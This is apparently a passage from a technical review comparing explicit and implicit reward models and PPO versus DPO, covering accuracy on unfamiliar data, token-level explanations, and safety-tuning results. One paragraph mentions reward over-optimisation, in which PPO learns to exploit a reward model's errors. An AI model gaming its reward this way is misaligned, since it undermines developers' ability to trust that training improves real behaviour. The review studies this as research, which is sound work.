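Lin and colleagues made the first systematic comparison. They trained both kinds of reward model from three models that could already follow instructions (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B), each time using one of three preference datasets. HH-RLHF contains people's judgments of conversations with Claude, Arena contains votes from Chatbot Arena, and UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's judgments of answers from several models. They then tested each reward model on held-out pairs from its own training dataset and on five other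 datasets: the remaining two, OpenAI's summary judgments, and two more collections of judged answers, Nectar and WebGPT.

| Model | Trained on | Same set, implicit | Same set, explicit | Other sets, implicit | Other sets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
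| Gemma-7B | Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

The implicit and explicit reward models were about equally accurate in distribution, averaging 76.7% and 76.6% respectively. On the out-of-distribution sets, the explicit model was more accurate in every row of the results, averaging 66.3% compared with 63.5% for the implicit one. Lin and colleagues summarise this difference as 3% on average and 7% at most. Explicit models were more accurate in 52.4% of the comparisons in distribution and 95.2% out of distribution.

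Those two percentages are consistent with 11 and 20 wins out of 21 comparisons, so each comparison probably averages over several test sets. Results on single test sets are less one-sided. In the breakdown for Gemma-2B, the explicit model was ahead in 11 of 15 cases, but the implicit reward trained on Arena was about a point better on both UltraFeedback and Nectar. The breakdown also implies that the explicit model's average lead was only about 2 points, compared with 3.7 in the table above.

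The training also differed slightly. DPO made two passes through the data, while the explicit models made one pass at five times the learning rate. Lin and colleagues chose the settings that gave each method its best accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. This makes the comparison fair in distribution, but a second pass over the same pairs could itself make a reward less accurate on other data.

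The five other sets change the prompts and the responses together, so Lin and colleagues also tested each shift separately, using only Gemma-2B. For prompt shift they moved from Reddit summaries to news summaries, and for response shift they used new answers to UltraFeedback prompts. The new answers came from two versions of LLaMA-3-8B, one of them trained with further rounds of DPO, and GPT-4 judged them. The explicit model was more accurate under both shifts. The response-shift result is weaker evidence of better generalisation than it appears, because the explicit Gemma-2B model already led by 2.7 points on UltraFeedback without the shift.

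### What three points are worth

At the average accuracies above, the explicit model would misrank 337 of 1,000 unfamiliar pairs and the implicit reward 365. The implicit reward's improvement over the 50% accuracy of guessing is 83% as large as the explicit model's.

The true difference is probably somewhat larger, because the test labels contain errors. If a label is right with probability $q$, a reward with true accuracy $a$ has measured accuracy $qa + (1-q)(1-a)$, so the difference between two rewards shrinks by a factor of $2q-1$. OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on 73% of Reddit summary pairs. If their errors were independent, each was right about 84% of the time. With labels of that quality, a measured lead of 2.8 points would correspond to a true lead of about 4.

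The choice of training data and base model matters just as much as the choice between explicit and implicit rewards. The explicit Gemma-2B model trained on UltraFeedback was 2.9 points more accurate than the one trained on Arena, averaged over three sets that neither had seen. The implicit rewards of Gemma-7B averaged 66.1%, compared with 64.0% for the explicit Gemma-2B models. Accuracy fell by 10 points for explicit models and 13 for implicit rewards when they were tested on other datasets, although part of that drop may only mean that some test sets have noisier labels. A new dataset is not always unfamiliar. On Arena pairs, the explicit Gemma-2B model trained on UltraFeedback scored 74.4%, slightly above the 74.1% of the model trained on Arena itself.

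A small difference in accuracy could have larger effects when a reward is used to choose among many responses. Lin and colleagues tested this with iterative DPO. They trained Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then sampled eight responses from it for each prompt in a new set. They scored the responses with either the explicit reward model or the implicit reward, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as a new preference pair for another round of DPO.

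| Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval | Before DPO | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit model scores responses | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| Implicit reward scores responses | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

The extra rounds added 3.8 points with the explicit reward model and 1.0 with the implicit one. That is a big difference for a developer deciding how to label new responses, but it is uncertain. With AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, the final difference of 2.7 points has a standard error of roughly 1.7 if the two sets of verdicts are independent, and the scores are reported without any spread over repeated runs. One experiment of this kind also can't settle whether the difference in accuracy generally carries over to the tuned models.

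Tests of ready-made reward models show wider differences. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, the implicit reward of a DPO-tuned Llama-3.1-8B ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 61.9% for InternLM2-7B-Reward and 70.0% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. But the models' training data also differed, so the type of reward may explain little of the gap.

The three-point advantage in accuracy looks real but modest. It would justify training a separate reward model to label new responses, at least where the extra training takes little compute. But that model still misranks a third of the pairs on unfamiliar data, so the advantage would not be enough reason to trust it there.

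### How the score depends on particular tokens

The difference in accuracy is surprising, because the two reward models can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced it to the only remaining difference between them, which is how the score is computed from the network.

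A language model converts the text so far into a vector $h$, its hidden representation. To predict the next token, it uses a matrix $U$ with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The inner product of a row with $h$ gives that token's score, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. An explicit reward model computes a single weighted sum of the representation of the whole prompt and response, $r(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y}\rangle$. The implicit reward adds up log probabilities token by token, so it depends directly on the rows of $U$ for the response's tokens.

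Suppose, for example, a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement. In training, the preferred answer is "yes" and the rejected answer is "no". The test pair is "sure" and "never". Razin and colleagues simplify by freezing the network that produces $h$, so training changes only $u$ or $U$.

For the explicit model, one training step on the pair $(y^+, y^-)$ changes the reward of a test answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ by

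$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\big\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the reward currently ranks the training pair wrongly. The words of the test answer enter only through its representation. If the network represents "sure" much as it represents "yes", the inner product is positive and the reward of "sure" rises. Pretrained networks do tend to represent similar meanings by similar vectors.

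For the implicit reward with one-token answers, the softmax's normalising term is the same for both answers and cancels. The difference in reward between answers $a$ and $b$ is then

$$r(x,a)-r(x,b) = \beta\,\big\langle (U_a - U_a^0) - (U_b - U_b^0),\; h_x\big\rangle,$$

with $U^0$ the matrix before training. Training on "yes" and "no" moves only the rows for "yes" and "no". The rows for "sure" and "never" stay where they were, so their difference in reward remains exactly zero and the accuracy remains 50%, however long the training lasts. Razin and colleagues prove this for all one-token answers that are missing from the training data. They also prove that the explicit model ends up ranking correctly at least those pairs that the widest-margin separator of the training representations ranks correctly. So the guarantee for the explicit model is only as good as the representations.

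Longer answers can fare worse than 50%. The change in a test answer's reward is then a sum over every pairing of one of its tokens with a token from a training answer. For a preferred training answer, each pairing contributes the similarity of the two contexts multiplied by a coefficient

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[\text{same token}] - p_1 - p_2 + s.$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability of the test token in the training context, $p_2$ is the probability of the training token in the test context, and $s$ measures how far the two next-token distributions overlap. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 50% and "certainly" 30% in both contexts, with the rest spread thinly over other words, then $s$ is $0.5^2 + 0.3^2$, or 0.34. Training on "yes" then has a coefficient of 0.34 for "yes" in the test answer but −0.46 for "certainly". Because the probabilities must sum to 1, a reward increase for one word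 can lower the reward of its near-synonym. With one-token answers, the good and the bad test answer fall by the same amount, so the effect cancels. In longer answers, the effect may not cancel because the contexts differ.

Razin and colleagues tested this while training all the weights. They used 80 statements for training and 40 for testing, with four handwritten replies that agree and four that disagree. One preferred reply was "In my view, the answer is yes", and one rejected reply was "My judgement: no". With these wordings, both reward models were 100% accurate, even on new statements. When the replies were reworded, for example to "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit model's accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit model's fell to about 2%.

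A reward that merely failed to recognise the new words would score about 50%, so something else lowered the score to 2%. The wording is a likely cause. Both reworded agreeing replies begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected replies from training, but none of the preferred ones do. A reward that had learned to penalise an opening "My" would rank the reworded pairs backwards. That fits the theory well, but the 2% may then depend heavily on the choice of words. There were only two reworded replies on each side, and other paraphrases might have given a figure closer to 50%.

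### Reworded answers and new subjects

The more realistic tests used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with three runs per model, and confirmed that both kinds fitted the training data almost perfectly. They then distinguished two kinds of shift. In a token-level shift, GPT-4.1 paraphrases or translates the answers, which changes their wording but keeps their meaning. In a domain shift, the subject changes from general chat to mathematics and code. RewardBench and RewardMATH are public test sets for reward models.

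| Accuracy after training on UltraFeedback | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Same pairs, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| Same pairs, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| Same pairs, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |

Under token-level shifts, the explicit model was more accurate on all three versions, by 6 points on average. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to such shifts. The table is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because the explicit model already led by 10.6 points on the original wording. Paraphrasing left that lead almost unchanged, and translation cut it by more than half.

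After paraphrasing, the implicit reward kept 54% of its advantage over chance (50% accuracy), compared with 74% for the explicit model. After translation into French, the implicit reward kept 79% and the explicit model 58%. Translation replaces nearly every word, so a reward that depended mainly on particular tokens should have lost the most accuracy in French. Perhaps translation preserves cues such as length, names and layout that a thorough paraphrase removes.

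Razin and colleagues attribute the lead on the original wording to the same cause, since held-out answers also use different words from the training answers. This is plausible, but it fits poorly with the 2024 results, in which explicit models trained on UltraFeedback led by less than 2 points in distribution. The earlier study trained on about 100,000 pairs. An implicit reward may need many more examples to cover enough wordings, in which case the token problem would be partly a shortage of data.

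A control experiment with another type of reward supports the token-based explanation. This reward is the probability that the language model replies "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. Like the implicit reward, it depends on token probability, but the token is always the same, whatever the answer's wording. It averaged 66.6% accuracy on the paraphrased and translated pairs, compared with 66.5% for the explicit model and 60.2% for the implicit reward.

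Under domain shift, the implicit reward was instead 22 points better than the explicit reward on RewardBench mathematics, 8 points better on code and equal on RewardMATH. Razin and colleagues do not establish why. For code, sensitivity to tokens may help. Both rewards gave the two programs in a pair unusually similar scores, which is to be expected if a correct program and a faulty one differ by only a few characters.

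Training on mathematics instead produced the largest difference in these more realistic tests. With 1,000 RewardMATH pairs, both rewards reached 97% in distribution. On RewardBench mathematics, which now counts as a token-level shift because the subject is the same, the explicit model scored 98.8% and the implicit reward 51.5%. Both scored slightly below 50% on chat answers, so their similar scores show only that neither had learned anything useful about chat. On code, the implicit reward again scored higher, at 74.0% to the explicit model's 60.4%.

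The implicit reward's success on new subjects is not settled. Lin and colleagues also tested Gemma-2B on RewardBench, whose reasoning section consists of mathematics and code. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit model led on that section by 83.0% to 71.7%, the opposite of what Razin and colleagues found. After training on Arena, the implicit reward led by 73.6% to 62.0%. Evidently, the base model, the training pairs and the number of pairs can change which reward is more accurate, by margins much larger than the 3-point average. A developer who cares about one target would do better to test both rewards on a few hundred judged pairs from it than to rely on the average.

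### Is writing a good answer harder than recognising one?

Another explanation for the implicit reward's weakness is that a DPO-trained model's probabilities both score answers and generate them, whereas an explicit reward model only scores. If good answers are harder to write than to recognise, the implicit reward is harder to learn. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper, argues this and reports that a model needs more capacity to fit the DPO objective. It also attributes the weakness to the large vocabulary, in which most tokens are rare, and proposes removing the softmax from the implicit reward. This second explanation is close to the token account, since the softmax makes tokens compete for probability.

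*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. An explicit reward model can score an answer once it is complete. An implicit one has to divide its score among the tokens, and the probability of each token should already reflect how well all the possible continuations would turn out. In reinforcement learning terms, the implicit model has to learn a Q-function, which is often more complicated than the reward itself.

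Swamy and colleagues compared explicit and implicit rewards on Reddit summaries with Pythia models, using the same starting model and data for each reward. On held-out pairs the explicit model did best, followed by an implicit reward without a reference model and then by the DPO reward. The order was the same when each reward was used to pick the best of many summaries. An explicit model much smaller than the one writing the summaries also picked nearly as well as one of equal size, which suggests that judging summaries is a fairly simple task. Swamy and colleagues infer that implicit rewards do worse on unfamiliar responses because they are already less accurate in distribution. That can't fully explain the gap, because in the 2024 comparison the explicit and implicit rewards were equally accurate in distribution but still differed out of distribution.

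Razin and colleagues use a counterexample to dispute the premise that a model must learn to generate good answers before its implicit reward can rank them correctly. They construct a new model by multiplying the reference model's probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leaving the incorrect answers alone, and rescaling so that the total is 1. The implicit reward of every correct answer then exceeds that of every incorrect one by exactly $\delta$, so its accuracy is perfect. Yet the chance of generating a correct answer has grown by at most the factor $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is about 148 when $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.5$. If the reference model generates a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new model does so at most 148 times in a trillion, despite the perfect accuracy of its implicit reward.

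Razin and colleagues then looked for the same thing in practice using Hamiltonian cycles, which are easy to check but hard to find. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. They trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each paired with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit reward model 98.0%. When asked to write a route itself, the DPO-trained model produced no valid ones, even for the networks it had trained on.

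This refutes the simple form of the argument, but not all of Swamy and colleagues' version. Their claim is about how many examples training needs, and the proof shows only that a suitable set of probabilities exists, not that training will find it or how many examples that would take. The puzzle may also suit an implicit reward particularly well. An invalid route contains at least one step between unconnected points, so a model can detect the error at a single token, whereas no single token reveals that a summary has left out the main point.

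The two accounts may each explain part of the difference, and there are other possible explanations. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that a given language model can express only some reward functions. When the true reward is not among them, fitting DPO can reverse the order of preferences. Razin and colleagues ruled out two simpler causes for Llama-3.1-8B. The pattern persisted when they dropped the reference model from the implicit reward, and when they had the explicit model average the representations of all the response's tokens.

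A task where writing is as easy as judging would help distinguish between the explanations. Swamy and colleagues built one by limiting summaries to two words, but they compared the win rates of tuned models, not the accuracy of the two rewards. The explicit model's lead in accuracy should disappear on such summaries if it comes from the difficulty of generation, but if it comes from dependence on tokens, it should remain whenever the test summaries use words that were absent from training.

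## Training through a reward model or directly on preferences

An accurate reward helps only if training turns it into better responses. PPO does this through an explicit reward model and DPO works directly on the preference pairs, but they also differ in other ways, so a win for PPO doesn't show that the reward model was the reason. Comparisons of the two often mix up three differences:

- The reward can be explicit or implicit.
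- The training responses can be fresh (generated by the model during training) or fixed in advance.
- Training can include extra prompts for which nobody has compared any responses.

Online DPO, the iterative procedure that Lin and colleagues used, applies the ordinary DPO loss to pairs of responses newly sampled from the model being trained, which shows that these differences can be separated.

| Method | Reward | Responses | Can use extra prompts |
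|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, GRPO | Explicit | Fresh | Yes |
| DPO | Implicit | Fixed | No |
| Online DPO with a reward model | Explicit | Fresh | Yes |
| Online DPO scored by its own implicit reward | Implicit | Fresh | Yes |

An explicit reward model could help transfer because it was about 3 points more accurate on unfamiliar pairs in Lin and colleagues' comparison. Training on newly generated responses could also help, because tuning moves the model away from the responses that raters compared, and feedback on its current responses can correct its current mistakes. New responses also change how the KL penalty works. PPO measures the distance from the reference model on responses the model now generates, whereas DPO compares the two models only on the responses in its fixed dataset.

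The most direct way to extend training to a new domain is to add prompts from it. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompts for reinforcement learning as a separate dataset from the preference pairs. A developer with judgments about Reddit summaries could therefore collect news articles, have the model summarise them, and score the summaries with the Reddit-trained reward model, without needing raters to see any news summaries. The result would depend on the reward model's accuracy on news, which was good in OpenAI's 2020 test. Standard DPO can't use an article unless it comes with a pair of judged summaries.

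### Responses that nobody compared

A preference dataset covers a response if the response appears in at least one of its pairs. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of what can happen to responses the data do not cover. A prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain a single comparison, in which $y_1$ beat $y_2$, so $y_3$ is not covered.

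| Probability of each response | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A model that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Model trained with PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If $a$ and $b$ are the tuned model's probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$, the DPO loss here is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. It reaches its minimum when $b$ is 0, whatever $a$ is. DPO can therefore also move probability from the winner, $y_1$, to $y_3$, which no rater has seen. PPO can't do this, because the KL penalty is infinite for a response that the reference model never produces.

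Xu and colleagues prove more generally that every solution PPO can find also minimises the DPO loss, but not the reverse. The second half of that result depends on the zero in the table, whereas real language models give every response some probability. Suppose that the reference model gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest equally, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. PPO's optimal policy would then also give $y_1$ a probability of 0.1 and $y_3$ 0.9 if the reward model scored $y_2$ very low and $y_3$ 0.84 above $y_1$. A difference of 0.84 corresponds to a prediction that only 70% of raters would prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$. The reward model could easily make that error, since it wasn't trained on any comparison with $y_3$ either. PPO is safer here only to the extent that the reward model scores unseen responses sensibly.

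DPO won't necessarily end up favouring $y_3$. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that the DPO loss leaves the probabilities of uncovered responses undetermined, then look at how training changes them. After one step on a single pair, the preferred response and a response with a similar meaning became more likely, the rejected response became less likely, and the probabilities of unrelated responses hardly changed. After a step on many pairs at once, however, many of the preferred responses became less likely.

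Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, trace this loss to the slope of DPO's loss function. If the preferred response is ten times as probable as the rejected one, the function is ten times as sensitive to a change in the rejected response's probability as to the same change in the preferred one's. Training therefore focuses increasingly on suppressing rejected responses. This also suppresses preferred responses, which often share words with the rejected ones, and because probabilities add up to 1, other responses gain. In a simulation with four prompts and ten responses, two of which appeared in no pair, the preferred responses first gained probability and then lost it to the unseen ones. The effect was mild when the model was likely to generate both responses in each pair before training, as it is with fresh responses.

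Raising the probability of unseen responses is sometimes desirable, because every response to a new kind of prompt is unseen and successful transfer means making the good ones more likely. It is difficult to control which ones gain. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) tested the worst case in a simulation that treated every response as unrelated to the others. It gave 500 responses random rewards and included only half of them in the 10,000 training pairs. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, and could favour a poor unseen response over the best one. But a language model represents similar responses similarly, so what it learns about the responses in its training pairs can guide it on unseen ones.

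DPO can still fail when the data cover every response. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses in which DPO learns the right order or the reverse, depending on how often raters compared each pair. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that a single comparison involving a bad response can mislead DPO and several related methods even when the data cover the good responses well.

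Sampling fresh responses during training doesn't guarantee coverage of good ones. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) gives an example with two possible responses, where the reference model almost never generates the better one. Online DPO then samples only the worse response, so it has nothing to compare it with and the model doesn't change. Similarly, if a reference model writes a good news summary once in a million attempts, 25 sampled summaries per article will almost never include one.

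*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) also fixes the flaw in the three-response example without a reward model or fresh responses. It replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of the tuned and reference models' probabilities. The mixture can't fall to zero, so suppressing the rejected response soon does little to reduce the loss. With one pair, the only remaining optimum gives the preferred response a probability of 1.

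### PPO against DPO in 2024

By 2024, DPO was doing well on academic benchmarks while the best-known commercial chatbots used PPO. Xu and colleagues set out to explain the discrepancy by comparing the methods on dialogue, safety and programming. Their safety experiment used Llama 2 7B and SafeRLHF, a set of response pairs labelled for both helpfulness and safety. Separate evaluation models scored the results:

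| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| The same, then DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Added SFT on safe responses, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Added SFT on safe responses, then four rounds of online DPO | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| Added SFT on safe responses, then PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

The added SFT stage brought the model's responses closer to those in the preference data, and DPO's safety rate rose by 16 points. Online DPO, which trains on fresh responses scored by a learned reward model, then matched PPO's safety rate. Filtering the fixed pairs helped almost as much. Plain DPO reached 95.8% after the researchers dropped pairs whose two responses were both safe or both unsafe, so part of its weakness came from noisy or irrelevant comparisons. Online DPO remained far less helpful than PPO even though both used fresh responses and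 an explicit reward, so those two features can't explain the gap.

On dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses in 42% of comparisons with DPO and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. PPO led online DPO by 36% to 28%, so training DPO on fresh responses narrowed PPO's lead from 12 points to 8.

The programming experiments used no learned reward model. PPO got its reward from running each program on test cases, and results on the same test cases determined the winners and losers for online DPO. With five attempts per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of the easiest problems in the APPS benchmark after SFT, 34.2% after online DPO and 44.4% after PPO. Online DPO made the model worse even though the labels were good and the responses were mostly fresh.

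Yet PPO had scored only 18.0% before the researchers normalised the advantages, enlarged the batches and let the reference model change slowly during training. Those changes raised its score by 26 points, more than twice its final lead over online DPO. A team with a less careful version of PPO would have reached the opposite conclusion. On CodeContests, a harder benchmark, ordinary DPO solved no problems and wrote meaningless code. This looks like a failed training run, so it is weak evidence about DPO in general.

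All of these tests used new prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts. They measure what happens when the model's responses move away from the training responses, but not whether the behaviour transfers to another kind of prompt.

### Why online training helped in 2025

Swamy and colleagues used the DPO loss for both methods to remove the difference in optimiser. They trained two copies of the same SFT model using the same human judgments of Reddit summaries. One copy trained directly on the judged pairs. For the other, they fitted a reward model to those pairs, sampled 25 summaries of each post, and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. They kept all other settings the same, including the number of training steps in the main comparison, and repeated each run with three random seeds. With GPT-4o as the judge, the reward-model method, called online DPO, won by 10 to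 12 points. Its lead stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the human judgments.

In theory there should have been no lead. The reward model's only information about human preferences came from the same pairs, and sampling new summaries adds no new human judgments. Swamy and colleagues also prove that the two procedures give the same model if the explicit and implicit rewards can express the same functions and training finds the exact optimum. They then tested several explanations for the lead.

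One was that extra training examples make optimisation easier even if they carry no new information. To test this, the researchers added posts without judgments from the SFT dataset and had the reward model rank new summaries of them. This nearly tripled the training set but barely changed the win rate. The added posts were the same kind of Reddit posts as before, so the experiment doesn't show what unlabelled news articles would have done for news summaries.

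Another possibility was that reward models benefit more from the varied sources of the human-judged summaries. To test this, the researchers built a narrower dataset from the SFT model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. With this dataset, a round of online DPO starting from the SFT model did about as well as ordinary DPO. Both methods trained on summaries by the same model, and it made little difference whether the labels came directly from GPT-4o or from a reward model trained on GPT-4o's choices.

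This control suggests that much of the original lead came from the source of the summaries rather than the explicit reward. The test is confounded, though, because the labels also changed from human judgments to GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was also the final judge. A further round of training on summaries from the DPO-trained model still brought an improvement, so it seems to matter that the responses come from the current version of the model.

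Swamy and colleagues prefer an explanation based on their argument that judging a summary is easier than writing one. In their account, training tends to find a fairly simple reward model, so reinforcement learning only has to search among language models that are optimal for some simple reward. Ordinary DPO searches among all possible language models and needs more data to find a good one.

If this is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. In one test, with two-word summaries, online training added only about 1 point. Another test rewarded overlap with a human-written reference summary, so a judge would have to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. Online training added nothing in that test, although the model could still improve, since a second pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly.

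Both results fit the prediction, but coverage could also explain them. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so fixed pairs cover a larger share of them. In the overlap test, the original pairs already came from the model's own summaries. Fresh responses therefore had less to add in both cases. A test with long summaries and an equally hard judging task, but with pairs written by other models, would help distinguish the two explanations.

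*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows theoretically that an explicit reward model and a DPO-trained model need the same amount of data if a response is treated as a single choice and the reward is a weighted sum of its features. The paper therefore looks for a difference between the two in responses of several tokens.

### Offline methods that kept up

The strongest evidence against a general advantage for PPO comes from prompts that differ from the training data. Janiak and colleagues tuned LLaMA-7B on a mixture of ordinary instructions and pairs in which one response to a harmful request was safe and the other unsafe. They then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests, both from the training source, PKU-SafeRLHF, and from two other collections:

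| Harmful requests answered | PKU-SafeRLHF (source) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |

DPO did better than PPO on BeaverTails and almost equally well on DataAdvisor, although it trained on fixed responses. Both models refused at most about 5% of harmless requests, so they did not achieve these results by refusing everything. KTO and ORPO also trained on fixed responses but did much worse, so the choice among these offline methods mattered more here than the choice between PPO and DPO.

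Best-of-16 used the same reward model as PPO, yet it complied with most of the DataAdvisor requests. An explicit reward evidently isn't enough when the model generating the candidates has had no safety training. The results come from one small model with separate settings for each method, so the exact ranking of the methods may not hold elsewhere. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that fixed responses prevent transfer.

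PPO had a smaller generalisation gap than DPO on one group of unfamiliar datasets (0.100 against 0.121) but a larger gap on another (0.079 against 0.047), averaged over the five qualities that Janiak and colleagues measured. Karouzos and colleagues' experiments also showed no large advantage for any method on news when they started from Llama, with DPO, PPO and GRPO finishing within 1.6 points of one another.

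An explicit reward model also adds a risk, because PPO can learn to exploit the model's errors. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that DPO avoided this problem and outperformed PPO, but that a reinforcement learning method with stronger safeguards outperformed DPO. The paper attributes DPO's weaker result partly to its inability to explore new responses.

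Fixed pairs can also provide some of the benefit of fresh ones. *WPO* (2024) gives more weight to pairs whose responses the current model would be likely to write. It worked best with a mixture of fixed and fresh responses, and fresh rejected responses mattered more than fresh preferred ones. This makes sense if the main benefit of fresh responses is to expose the model's current mistakes.

### A bound for RLHF and a robust version of DPO

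Theory might offer a guarantee where experiments disagree. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far a tuned model falls short of the best possible one on new prompts. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training prompts, so four times as many prompts halve it. Stopping after a limited number of training steps adds another term to the bound.

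The proof makes strong assumptions. The reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response, $r(x,y) = \langle\theta, \phi(x,y)\rangle$, and training must have access to the true reward. A feature coverage condition also requires that, as the training set grows, its prompts cover more of the directions in which features can vary, until little of any response's feature vector lies outside the covered directions. Finally, the proof assumes that the new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts.

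The bound therefore doesn't apply to a move from Reddit to news. If accuracy about dates matters for news but never varies among summaries of Reddit posts, the model can't learn that feature's weight. Under a stricter condition, in which the training features vary in every direction, training on enough prompts recovers all the weights exactly. The model would then also be optimal on news, provided the same weights apply there. The researchers regard the stricter condition as unrealistic. Because they assume the true reward is known, their result isn't evidence for using an explicit reward over an implicit one.

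A different approach is to prepare DPO for a shift during training. Distributionally robust methods minimise the worst loss over a set of distributions close to the training distribution. Earlier versions of robust DPO either allowed for a change in the data as a whole or concentrated on one source of change, such as wrong labels. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, handle three sources together:

- For a change in the mix of users or topics, training gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss.
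- For a change in prompts, it shifts the numerical representation of each prompt in the direction that hurts the model most, within a set distance.
- For a change in preferences, it assumes that up to a fraction $\rho$ of the labels may flip.

Allowing for flipped labels changes the loss for a pair to $\log(1+e^{-m}) + \rho\max(m,0)$, where $m$ is the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. The ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as $m$ grows, but this loss is lowest at $m = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$. With $\rho$ at 0.05, the minimum is at about 2.9, which corresponds to 95% confidence in the label, and training does not push $m$ beyond it.

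Jian and Yang simulated a prompt shift by replacing words in the prompts with synonyms. For a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the share of pairs ranked correctly rose from 83.2% with DPO to 85.5% with their method. In the worst group, it rose from 77.0% to 82.6%. Most of the worst-group gain can't be credited to robustness against new prompts, because the method also raised worst-group accuracy from 77.8% to 85.1% without the shift.

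Swapping synonyms is a far milder change than moving from Reddit to news, and ranking given pairs is easier than writing good responses. The method also assumes that the candidate responses stay the same. Its loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared responses, so both could still lose probability to a third. The method makes DPO more conservative about prompts and labels but doesn't address responses missing from the preference data.

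### Which difference matters

Fresh responses have the best support of the three, at least when the prompts stay similar. They account for much of the improvement from ordinary to online DPO, and a reward model is a practical way to label them, because raters can't keep up with a model that changes during training. An explicit reward model may also label them better than an implicit reward does, but the evidence for this is Lin and colleagues' single iterative experiment with a small model.

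None of this establishes that fresh responses improve transfer to new kinds of prompt, where DPO has often matched PPO. Extra prompts are the most promising of the three for that purpose, and the least tested. The missing experiment is to run online DPO from Reddit judgments with and without unlabelled news articles as extra prompts, score the responses once with an explicit reward model and once with the implicit reward, and have people judge the news summaries.

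## Values or surface features: preference data that fit two lessons

OpenAI's raters often preferred the longer of two Reddit summaries. A reward model trained on their judgments may learn to reward coverage of the post or to reward length. Both rules fit the training data equally well as long as they favour the same summaries. They disagree only when a short summary covers everything that matters. An implicit reward's dependence on particular tokens is another example of relying on a surface feature.

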